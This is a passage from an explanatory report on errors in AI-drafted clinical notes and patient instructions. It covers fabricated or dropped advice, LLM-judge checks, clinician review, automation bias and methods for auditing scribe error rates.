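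| Eczema: follow-up | Next week if no better | In 7–10 days if no better | In one week, no condition | In 10–14 days if no better, earlier if worse |

The gastroenteritis plan contains no added advice. It keeps the condition attached to the follow-up visit and presents the stool test as a possibility. However, it omits the time limit on paracetamol, and the assessment above it lists nausea, which nobody mentioned.

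It also recommends a rehydration solution called "diarrohide", although the patient instructions drafted from the same recording call it "Dioralyte". Perhaps Whisper mistranscribed the name and the verbatim-only rule made GPT-4o less likely to correct it, but both prompts also include an instruction to check the spelling of medications. The clinician also misspelled the name, as "diarolyte", in their own note.

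The rule did not stop every error in the eczema plan. The plan kept the condition for the follow-up visit but changed its timing from next week to in 7 to 10 days. The doctor had given that period for trying the creams, and the plan no longer includes a duration for them. GPT-4o seems to have attached the doctor's figure to the wrong instruction.

The antihistamine line has a similar weakness. The doctor first suggested loratadine or Piriton, and the patient said antihistamines hadn't helped. The doctor then offered fexofenadine as something stronger. The plan still recommends the earlier medicines, and it says the clinician has "prescribed" fexofenadine, when the doctor had said only "I can give" it. The doctor never clearly withdrew the first suggestion, so this isn't as clear an error as the thumb splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues. But a patient given this plan might take two antihistamines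 together. The instructions written without a rule mention only fexofenadine and are better on this point.

Neither plan contains the kind of general advice that fills the gastroenteritis instructions. The verbatim-only rule probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much, because the plans also went through a verification step and the two prompts asked for different kinds of document.

In the eczema note, the clinician named Betnovate and Cetraben, said how often to use each, and set the review at 10 to 14 days, though none of this came up in the conversation. A reviewer who checked that note against the transcript would find more unsupported details than in either AI draft.

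The clinician was entitled to choose the products. The note matches normal practice for Betnovate, which is usually applied once or twice a day, according to the NHS's *How and when to use betamethasone for skin*. The detail missing for the emollient could affect treatment. NHS Scotland's *Atopic eczema* recommends frequent, liberal, daily use, but a patient who relied on the instructions might apply it only when washing. A signed prescription could supply the products and frequencies, but it would not resolve the follow-up date, because the patient heard "next week" and the record has 10 to 14 days.

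In both notes, the clinician also recorded that the patient should return earlier if things got worse, but neither patient heard this. GPT-4o added a similar line to the gastroenteritis instructions. The line fails the transcript check but matches what the clinician apparently intended. A strict verbatim-only rule would have removed it, whereas asking the clinician to confirm it would keep it and make someone responsible for it.

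The clinician's note can also contain errors, though, so it shouldn't be treated as the correct answer. For *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners checked the history section of all 57 notes against the recordings and found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note.

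A senior clinician then reviewed two of the notes and confirmed two errors in the gastroenteritis note. One was a line saying that the man's wife and children had all been vomiting, when only one child had. GPT-4o's draft of the history got this right. The senior clinician found nothing wrong in the other note, where the practitioners had marked conditions that the consulting clinician had inferred but the patient had not stated. The same disagreement about what counts as support for a statement arises with AI drafts.

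### Whether the added advice was any good

An unsupported item can still be sound advice, so the table compares the unsupported and altered items with published guidance. For both conditions, it uses patient guidance from the NHS, Britain's public health service. For gastroenteritis, it also uses *Gastroenteritis in adults and older children* (Tidy, 2025), which summarises recommendations for doctors and draws on 2024 guidance from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. The last column again gives this reference's own judgments, and a clinician might sort some items differently.

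| Added or altered advice | Current guidance | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight glasses of fluid a day | Drink lots of fluids, with no daily target for everyone | Harmless for most adults |
| Avoid solid foods until symptoms improve | Eat when you feel able to | Doubtful |
| Reintroduce rice, bananas or toast | Light meals that are not fatty or spicy may be easier to tolerate | Harmless |
| Avoid tiring activities | Get plenty of rest | Harmless |
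| Return if gastroenteritis gets worse | Seek urgent advice for specific new signs, such as blood in the stool | Useful |
| Seek help for blood or severe pain | Urgent or emergency help, depending on the sign | Useful, but too vague |
| See the doctor about eczema in one week, with the diary | See a doctor if treatment is not helping | Harmless, but possibly a wasted visit |
| Call sooner if the eczema is no better | No early deadline for improvement | Doubtful |
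| Call sooner about new issues with the eczema | Urgent help for signs of infection | Useful, but too vague |

The advice to avoid solid food is the hardest to defend. The NHS recommends eating when you feel able to and says avoiding fatty or spicy food may help. Tidy's summary recommends a gradual return to the usual diet after rehydration. The American government's advice, NIDDK's *Eating, Diet, & Nutrition for Viral Gastroenteritis (“Stomach Flu”)*, states that most experts do not recommend fasting or a restricted diet, and that people can usually eat normally once their appetite returns, even if they still have diarrhoea. Diarrhoea usually takes five to seven days to stop, so a patient who waited for his symptoms to improve could go without solid food for several days longer than necessary.

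Rice, bananas and toast are part of an older diet for stomach bugs. Lahey's *What Is a Gastroenteritis Diet?* lists that diet among past recommendations and notes that some organisations no longer advise it. The foods are light and suit someone with little appetite, so the instruction is dated but not especially dangerous. It shows how a model can repeat once-standard advice, which a busy reviewer may remember from their own training.

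The target of eight glasses of fluid has no basis in this man's condition. For adults with signs of dehydration who can stay at home, Tidy recommends 200 to 400 ml of rehydration solution after each loose stool. This patient reported six or seven a day, which would come to between 1.2 and 2.8 litres. Nobody established that he was dehydrated, so the calculation may not apply to him. But if he became dehydrated, eight glasses might be too little, and meeting a fixed target could falsely reassure him.

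The warnings about blood and pain are probably the most valuable addition, because the doctor gave none. But they use the same instruction, "seek medical help promptly", for problems of different urgency. The NHS tells patients with bloody diarrhoea to call 111, its urgent advice line. For vomiting blood or a sudden, severe stomach ache, it tells them to call 999 or go to an emergency department. A patient who vomited blood and phoned his doctor's office for an appointment could believe he had followed the instructions.

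In the eczema draft, "any new issues" leaves the patient to decide which changes count. The NHS's *Atopic eczema* recommends urgent help if the skin leaks fluid, has pus-filled spots, becomes swollen or suddenly gets worse, or if the patient has a high temperature. These can be signs of infection. A clinician could add that list in less than a minute, and it would help a man with cracked, sore skin more than the model's phrase.

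Guidance can also reveal a problem in an item that the transcript supports. The doctor told the man with gastroenteritis to take two to three days off work, and the draft repeated this correctly. The NHS recommends staying off work until diarrhoea and vomiting have been gone for at least two days. The man had already been going to work with symptoms, and he could still be ill after three days at home. Because the transcript supports the doctor's advice, a reviewer would need to know the guidance to question it.

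## Checking a draft before the patient receives it

Few clinics could compare every set of patient instructions with its transcript line by line, as the check of the two mock consultations did. Software can compare them before anyone reads the draft. The clinician then reads and edits it, and the patient might notice any mistakes that remain.

### Software that compares the draft with the transcript

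The usual automatic check is an LLM judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such judges work on clinicians' notes. The same team carried out the August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes.

The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in one place. One note contained every fact on a checked list from the transcript, and the other lacked one of those facts or had a detail added or altered. They tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs varied in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether the software asked it once or eight times.

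For each design, the team calculated how often the judge rated the flawed note below its correct version:

paired score = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Guessing would score 0.5. Two of the designs showed the same gap when the team ran them on a Gemini model.

The judge can check an invented line about ice by looking for it in the transcript, but a missing warning leaves no text to check, so the judge has to work out what the draft should have included.

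In everyday use, the judge sees a single draft without a correct version to compare it to. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of incomplete notes and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged at least 40% of incomplete notes, but also about 32% of complete ones.

Rewording the prompt did little. The prompt for one judge in commercial use included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge also flagged 12% of complete notes. More time to reason raised a plain judge's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still far below judges' scores on added content.

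### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. One model lists the important facts from the transcript alone. Another removes doubtful entries and rates how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the software flags the note if a critical one is missing. This caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones.

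The flag has to depend on individual facts because each list had about 38 of them on average, so one missing fact barely changes the overall percentage. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their list and incomplete notes 92.9%, which is too close for a cut-off to separate them reliably.

A version that puts the same steps into one long prompt costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45. It caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. But it returns only a score, so the clinician can't see what may be missing. The fact-by-fact check can identify the missing item, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

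Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 drafts and 150 of them lack something important, a rate close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues verified an omission in their audit. The fact-by-fact check would catch about 37 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 850. Roughly three in five flags would be right, but 113 incomplete drafts would pass. Among the 940 drafts without a flag, 12% would still have an omission, compared with 15% before the check, so a clinician would learn very little from the absence of a flag.

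The 2.7% comes from three false alarms in 112 notes, so the true number of wrong flags could plausibly be from 8 to 65.

The team also ran both checks on 261 real notes from the commercial products, and the thresholds did not carry over. The table applies the measured rates to the same 1,000 drafts:

| Check | Omissions caught, of 150 | Complete drafts wrongly flagged, of 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact, on test notes | 37 | 23 |
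| Fact by fact, on real notes | 78 | 190 |
| Single prompt, on test notes | 55 | 53 |
| Single prompt, on real notes | 128 | 376 |
| Single prompt, on real notes with a new threshold | 48 | 44 |

Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did, so both checks raise far more flags. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be genuine omissions that the audit's strict standard rejected. The team made the single prompt usable again by resetting its threshold on the real notes, but did not try this with the fact-by-fact check. A clinic that buys such a tool should expect to check a sample of its own drafts by hand and use them to set the threshold.

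However, the fact-by-fact check scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented line doesn't remove any real fact from the note. A clinic that wants to catch these errors as well as omissions also needs an ordinary judge. The check also missed all 57 omissions in which a fact was deleted from one place but remained elsewhere in the note. In patient instructions, it could miss that a same-day warning appears in a paragraph about the knee but not under "When to call us", where a worried patient would look.

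All these tests used clinicians' notes. Patient instructions leave out most of the history and examination on purpose, so their fact list should contain only what the patient needs: medicines, tests, follow-up, home care and warnings. A shorter list might make the check easier, but the study did not test one.

### What clinicians change in the instructions

The most direct evidence on how clinicians edit these drafts comes from kidney clinics at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healio's *AI-drafted patient instructions in nephrology may be difficult to read, comprehend*, Kevin Shi and colleagues examined 19,691 visits between 2023 and 2025, 761 of them with an AI scribe. The median length was 1,451 characters (roughly 240 words) for AI-drafted instructions and 398 characters (about 65 words) for instructions people wrote, which were also easier to read.

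Clinicians edited a median of 37% of the AI-drafted instructions, and 79% of the changes were deletions. Unedited drafts had the worst reading scores. Shi concluded that AI scribes "do not produce ready-to-send" instructions.

The deletions may have removed fabrications, repetition, or sound explanations that the clinician thought unnecessary. The reported measures don't show which, because they cover length, reading level and edits, not errors. Clinicians also used the scribes more often for first visits, which may need longer instructions anyway. One benefit was that the odds of a visit producing written instructions were about twice as high with a scribe, so for some patients the alternative to a long draft may be no written instructions.

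Major, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery*, studied 1,007 consecutive summaries from one clinic. The summaries averaged a ninth-grade reading level, for readers aged about 14 or 15. Only six met the recommended sixth-grade level, and 15.3% met the eighth-grade level that Abridge aims for. The summaries date from December 2023 to May 2024, so current products may do better. Length was almost unrelated to reading level, which suggests that shortening a draft will not by itself make it easier to read.

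The comparison also depends on who would otherwise write the text. *Integration of AI-generated clinic letters in complex paediatric neurosurgery outpatient settings* compared 20 AI-written letters with 20 that consultants dictated. The AI letters were easier to read on two of four measures, with no significant difference on the other two.

Reading scores can even reward errors. Major and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

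grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For the knee visit, "If your knee has not settled in two weeks, we may consider an X-ray" has 14 words and 18 syllables, for a reading grade of 5.0. "You will have an X-ray in two weeks" drops the condition and makes the X-ray definite. It has 8 words and 9 syllables, for a grade of 0.8. Because dropping a condition can lower the grade, a clinic that tells its software to lower the reading level should check that the conditions are still there afterwards.

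### Errors that clinicians miss

Clinicians can edit drafts heavily and still miss the errors that matter. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained planted errors: one misspelled a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two missed an emergency. One of those two treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

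In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

The patients were fictitious, so these doctors had never spoken to them. A clinician who has just finished a visit should find it easier to notice a treatment they did not recommend, but might still overlook routine advice they never gave, such as ice for a strained knee. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation also contained planted errors. If errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may become less watchful.

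Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in this simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only roughly a quarter to a third of each. People do not seem to share the LLM judge's particular weakness with omissions. That is a reason to have the clinician concentrate on omissions, where the software helps least.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

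A study at NYU Langone Health is closer to the task of editing a draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors in training edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had two summaries, one by the treating physicians and one by GPT models from 2023, and the editors did not know which was which. They had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

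Editors who did not know whether AI or a physician had written each summary changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior doctors, who also did not know the source, then compared the edited versions. They judged the physicians' summary freer of invented or wrong content in 26% of comparisons and the AI summary freer in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI summaries were more complete.

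Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The completeness ratings support that, but the extra errors suggest that the editors also let more mistakes through. A manager who sees clinicians editing less each month can't tell from that alone whether the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped reading closely.

Careful review also takes time, which may cancel the benefit of having a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI reply than writing their own.

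### Links from each line to its source

After the study, NYU Langone and Epic changed the tool so that each fact in a summary links to the clinical note it came from. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small said clinicians also need to know that AI can persuade them its output is correct. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial of the tool, but neither source reports whether the links reduced errors.

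For patient instructions, the link should open the relevant part of the transcript, preferably with the audio. A clinician who doubts that they mentioned naproxen can then check without reading the whole conversation. It should also show several lines before and after, in case a condition or correction follows.

A developer can make links possible by requiring a reference for each line in the prompt, but a reference does not prove that the source supports the whole line. Links, like the LLM judge, are also weak at catching omissions. A missing warning has no line in the draft to link, so a clinician who clicks on every link could still approve a page that leaves out the most important advice. Links may also reassure people who never open them, so a clinic could measure how often its clinicians open them.

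According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone rates the AI text it produces for patients on readability, understandability, patient-centredness, accuracy and safety. Scoring these separately makes sense because a page that is friendly and easy to read can still contain the wrong dose.

### A reading order for the reviewer

A clinician with only a minute or two should first read the lines where an error could do the most harm. The order below is a suggestion based on the errors described in earlier sections, and no trial has tested it.

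1. Medicines and doses: compare each name, dose, frequency and duration with the signed order. Look for medicines that you stopped or only considered.
2. Tests and referrals: check whether you ordered each one, suggested it or merely mentioned it, and whether the patient still has to arrange it.
3. Follow-up conditions: look for the "if" and the time limit. "Come back next week if it is no better" should not have become an appointment.
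4. Warning signs: check that each sign has the action and deadline you gave for it.
5. Missing items: compare the page with what you remember telling the patient.

The reviewer checks medicines first because a patient can act on a wrong instruction the same day. In *AI and the Clinical Note*, Yazdany describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The plan at the visit was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". The largest group of failures in the audit by Fox and colleagues also involved allergies and medicines.

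Clinicians already correct many errors in the first two groups. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edited passages in 200 notes from two commercial AI scribes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of the passages and medicines in 27.3%. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg".

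Only 4.1% of the edited passages involved a change in certainty, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to". The drafts may have rarely overstated anything, or clinicians may have missed overstatements, which the study would not show because it recorded only what they changed. The errors in the mock consultations suggest that reviewers should deliberately look for conditions that the draft has dropped.

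The last step is easier if the clinician starts it before opening the draft, because it is hard to think of what a fluent page lacks after reading it. The clinician could first list the advice they gave, much as the fact-by-fact software does, and then tick off each item they find in the draft. For the knee visit, the list would have only four items: ibuprofen, rest, a possible X-ray and the same-day warning.

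This still won't reveal a warning that the clinician forgot to give. To find one, the clinician needs to ask what this patient could report by phone tomorrow that would worry them. The patient won't have heard a warning added at this stage, so a call or message may be worthwhile when the sign is urgent.

### What the patient can notice

Patients know some things better than their clinician does, so they can spot errors such as the wrong name, the wrong knee, an allergy they don't have or a medicine they stopped last year. They may also recognise advice that came from another clinic.

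Plausible advice is harder to judge. A line the patient doesn't recognize may be real advice they forgot. In the study by Laws and colleagues, patients could not accurately recall 15% of recommendations even with a prompt. Patients also remember advice they were never given, as 13 of 35 did with safety-netting advice in the study by Edwards and colleagues.

Suppose clinics send out 100 lines of advice and 10 are fabricated. Patients would fail to recognise about 14 of the 90 real lines. If they accepted fabricated lines as readily as those 13 patients remembered missing advice, they would accept about four of the 10 and question the other six. About six of the 20 lines they questioned would then be fabricated. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different patients and different questions. It suggests that clinic staff should check the recording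 or transcript when a patient questions a line, instead of assuming that the patient forgot.

Patients also have to understand a line before they can question it, and they can be content with a page whose terms they don't understand. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, three orthopaedic surgeons rated plain-language versions of 100 scan reports and gave them a median understandability score of five out of five. Of 100 volunteers from outside healthcare, 80% agreed that the text was appropriate, but only 47% agreed that they understood the terms in it.

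Some errors are almost impossible for patients to notice. The man with gastroenteritis had no reason to doubt the advice to avoid solid food, because it sounds like something a doctor would say.

### Giving the patient the recording or transcript

A recording can settle whether the doctor said something. It also preserves the doctor's tone and any conditions attached to the advice, so the woman with the sore knee could hear that the X-ray was only a possibility. The audio is better evidence than the transcript, which may contain the same speech recognition errors as the draft.

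A transcript is quicker to search, but a patient could mistake a doctor's question, such as the one mentioning "blood" in the gastroenteritis visit, for advice. Neither record shows whether the spoken advice was complete or sound.

The clinic also has to offer the record before deleting it. It is unclear whether patients who receive a recording catch more drafting errors. Many would probably not replay a whole visit to check one line, so linking each instruction to a short audio clip might be more useful.

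The clinician and patient can read the instructions together before the patient leaves, which requires no recording. Both still remember the conversation, and the patient can ask about anything unfamiliar while the clinician is there to correct it. This only works if the clinician has reviewed the draft by then. If the instructions arrive later, they can include a phone number and a request that the patient call about any line they don't recognise before acting on it.

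## Auditing a system and counting its errors

A clinician who corrects a draft protects one patient, but the clinic can't learn from that correction how often its software invents advice or drops a warning. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of drafts with the visits they came from. The error rate they find depends on both the software and the audit instrument, which consists of how reviewers search for errors, who the reviewers are and what instructions they follow.

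### A procedure for patient instructions

The steps below adapt methods from audits of clinicians' notes.

1. Keep the evidence: save the transcript, the unedited draft and the version the patient received, and the audio too if the clinic may keep it.
2. Sample the visits: choose them at random within groups such as specialty, language, and telephone or in-person visits. Clinicians should not pick them, because they will tend to remember the unusual ones.
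3. Split each draft into items: count one action or warning, together with its condition and deadline, as one item. "Come back next week if it is no better" is a single item.
4. Search for additions and omissions separately: for additions, start from each item in the draft and look for support in the transcript. For omissions, list what the patient needed to know from the transcript before opening the draft, then look for each point on the page.
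5. Judge each item against a written support standard, with examples of lines that just pass and just fail.
6. Grade the severity of each error by what could happen if the patient followed the wrong line or never received the missing one.
7. Have clinicians re-check a sample blind: mix the errors with items that the first reviewers accepted, and remove all the labels.

The third step matters because splitting the same page in different ways changes the share of unsupported items, which ranged from 30% to 57% in the mock gastroenteritis visit. Keeping the condition inside the item also helps reviewers notice hardening, because an item that is missing its "if" no longer matches the transcript.

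A clinic that has all three documents from the first step can also measure its review process. If 40 sampled drafts contained a serious error and 25 of the versions that patients received still contained it, the clinicians caught 15.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues is an unusually complete public example because they released their prompts, model versions and verified findings. The researchers work for Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and they did not test any of their own products.

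Researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations included the 57 PriMock57 recordings and 45 simulated American clinic visits from another public collection. The researchers wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of those, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 then searched every note 12 times, once for each of 11 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and once for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors. The model rated 7,780 of these as unimportant, and the team dropped them.

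Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, each checked the remaining 5,898 candidates against the full note and transcript. They had to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten. Some describe the same mistake, and the team estimates that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error. The rate was 24.8% excluding the invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented.

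The overall rate also depends on which consultations the team chose. The rate was 43.4% for notes from PriMock57, 28.3% for the American visits and 18.3% for the scripts with planted details. A clinic with a different mix of visits could see quite a different rate from the same software.

The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. The product with the lowest rate was given transcripts, while the other two were given replayed audio. Excluding the invented identities and dates also changes which product looks worst.

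Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had rejected. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. However, the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be real errors.

The two clinicians turned down only one of 46 items. Either the models had rejected genuine errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with anything that looked like a finding, and the test can't show which. Including items known to be correct would have helped, which is why the last step of the procedure above includes accepted items.

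The audit covered clinicians' notes, not patient instructions. Many of the errors were in the history and examination, which patient instructions mostly leave out. But patient instructions contain more advice, which a model can easily add to. Their rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 31.3% found in the audit.

### How the review instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much of the count came from their own method. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. They had first told the model to reject whatever it could. This time they told it to keep any finding, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

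| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified, of 1,295 | Share verified | Notes with an error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contained an error, depending on the standard. GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the total.

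None of these figures is the true rate. The lenient review kept all 134 errors the strict panel had verified and added 889 others, so the two instructions differ in how serious or certain an error must be to count. The clinicians' verdicts on the 13 rejected candidates suggest that people apply something closer to the lenient standard, but 13 is a very small sample.

A vendor that advertises a 3% error rate could be using a strict instruction, while one that reports 30% could be using a lenient one. To compare them, a buyer needs to see both instructions or run one instrument on both products. Augnito's two rates for the same notes, 35.2% and 9.1%, differed for a similar reason.

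The strict instruction did not affect all errors equally. These are the shares of candidates that survived it:

| Kind of error | Candidates | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. Hardening and omissions require more judgment about how firm a statement could fairly be or what the note should have included, so a model told to reject findings will usually find a reason. Hardened plans had the lowest rate of any category, but they can be serious. Of the 46 verified errors in which a planned test was recorded as done or an alternative was recorded as an order, 44 were graded critical in the audit.

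If an audit of patient instructions used this strict instruction, it would probably undercount hardening, one of the errors most likely to mislead a patient. A more mechanical rule could help. An item would count as hardened whenever the draft dropped an "if", "might" or "or" that limited the doctor's advice, and the reviewer would decide only how serious the change was.

The standard also has to specify where a fact must appear. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That may be fair for a clinician's note, but patient instructions need a stricter rule for warnings.

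Every figure in the audit leaves out errors that all 12 searches missed, and nobody has checked the 7,780 candidates that the team dropped at the start. The team also ran the instrument only once, so it is unclear how much the count would vary in a repeat audit of the same notes.

### Physicians who rate their own notes

Asking the clinician who held the visit to rate the draft is much simpler. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts in a survey that took a median of 38 seconds.

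The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the draft had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They graded each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. In 19 notes (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. One error graded 4 was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

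Some errors with lower grades would matter more in patient instructions. A draft that said "take for one month", when the doctor had made continuing the medicine conditional, scored only 2. Advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave scored 0. The published table groups errors scored 0 with notes that had no errors, so the 11.5% apparently excludes such invented advice.

About 32% of the Davis notes had at least one concern, almost the same as the 31.3% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Omissions were also similarly common, appearing in 18% of the Davis notes and 15.4% of those in the audit. These similarities could be a coincidence, because the methods have little in common. At Davis, an omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, whereas Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts and rejected most of the candidate errors.

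Self-rating misses errors that the physician doesn't notice or remember, which are the same errors that would pass an ordinary review. The physicians typically rated a note about four hours after the visit and did not compare it systematically with a transcript. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. But a physician can recognise an error that checking against the transcript would miss, such as a misheard drug name, so a short survey is a useful addition to an audit.

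### Comparison with human note-takers

An error rate for AI drafts doesn't show whether people would do better. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

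The largest gap was in a visit for back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions accents in two visits, background noise in one, and masks on both speakers in one.

The raters used a modified version of the PDQI-9, a scale that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. A total score can't show how many items a scribe invented, because a badly organised note with no fabrications may score the same as a tidy note with two. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency department notes with the PDQI-9, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

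In practice a clinician would edit the AI note before signing it, so the gap applies to the drafts, not the finished records. A similar study of patient instructions would be valuable because clinicians also forget things. In both mock consultations, the clinician's own note contained advice that the patient never heard.

### Comments from users

A feedback button in the scribe's app costs almost nothing and covers every visit. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco left about individual notes from Abridge's scribe. The physicians left 467 comments from 50,123 encounters, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote any, and one wrote 151.

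After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, the largest group (18.5%) concerned medicines, including wrong doses and unclear instructions for tapering. The next largest group concerned missing details in sleep medicine. These comments seem to have come mostly from a single specialist, so they are weak evidence of whether the software is worse in that field.

Comments can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but they can't be used to measure how often errors occur because, as Dai and colleagues point out, physicians may correct an error without reporting it. If serious errors had been as common in these encounters as in the rated notes at Davis, about 2,700 notes would have contained one, nearly six times the number of comments on any subject. A clinic could use the comments to decide which errors to look for in its next audit.

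### Why edit rates are a poor substitute

Edit rates, which measure how much clinicians change drafts, are popular with vendors and managers because software can calculate them without anyone reading a draft. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. In a pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health, providers left 21.1% of 494 rated notes unedited (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). In the outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts unchanged, although the researchers found some evidence of hallucinated or incorrect content.

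The main problem with counting corrections is that an error nobody corrects counts as correct. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 drafts, 15 of which contain an error. One reads closely and corrects 12, while the other corrects three. Judged by corrections, the second clinician's software seems to produce a quarter as many faulty drafts, but that clinician has sent out 12 faulty drafts, compared with the first clinician's three.

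Edits also vary with personal habit. At Davis, physicians' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that most editing consisted of deleting, merging and rephrasing text, which can happen even in a draft with no errors.

Many edits add things that the software could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment and plan in 30,000 notes from a commercial scribe. It estimates that over 45% contained at least one edit unsupported by the material the scribe's model had received, such as a result the clinician knew but never mentioned. The estimate multiplies the 57% of notes that a model flagged by the 80% of flags that a researcher confirmed in a sample of 20. With such a small sample, the true figure could plausibly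 be anywhere from a third to a half.

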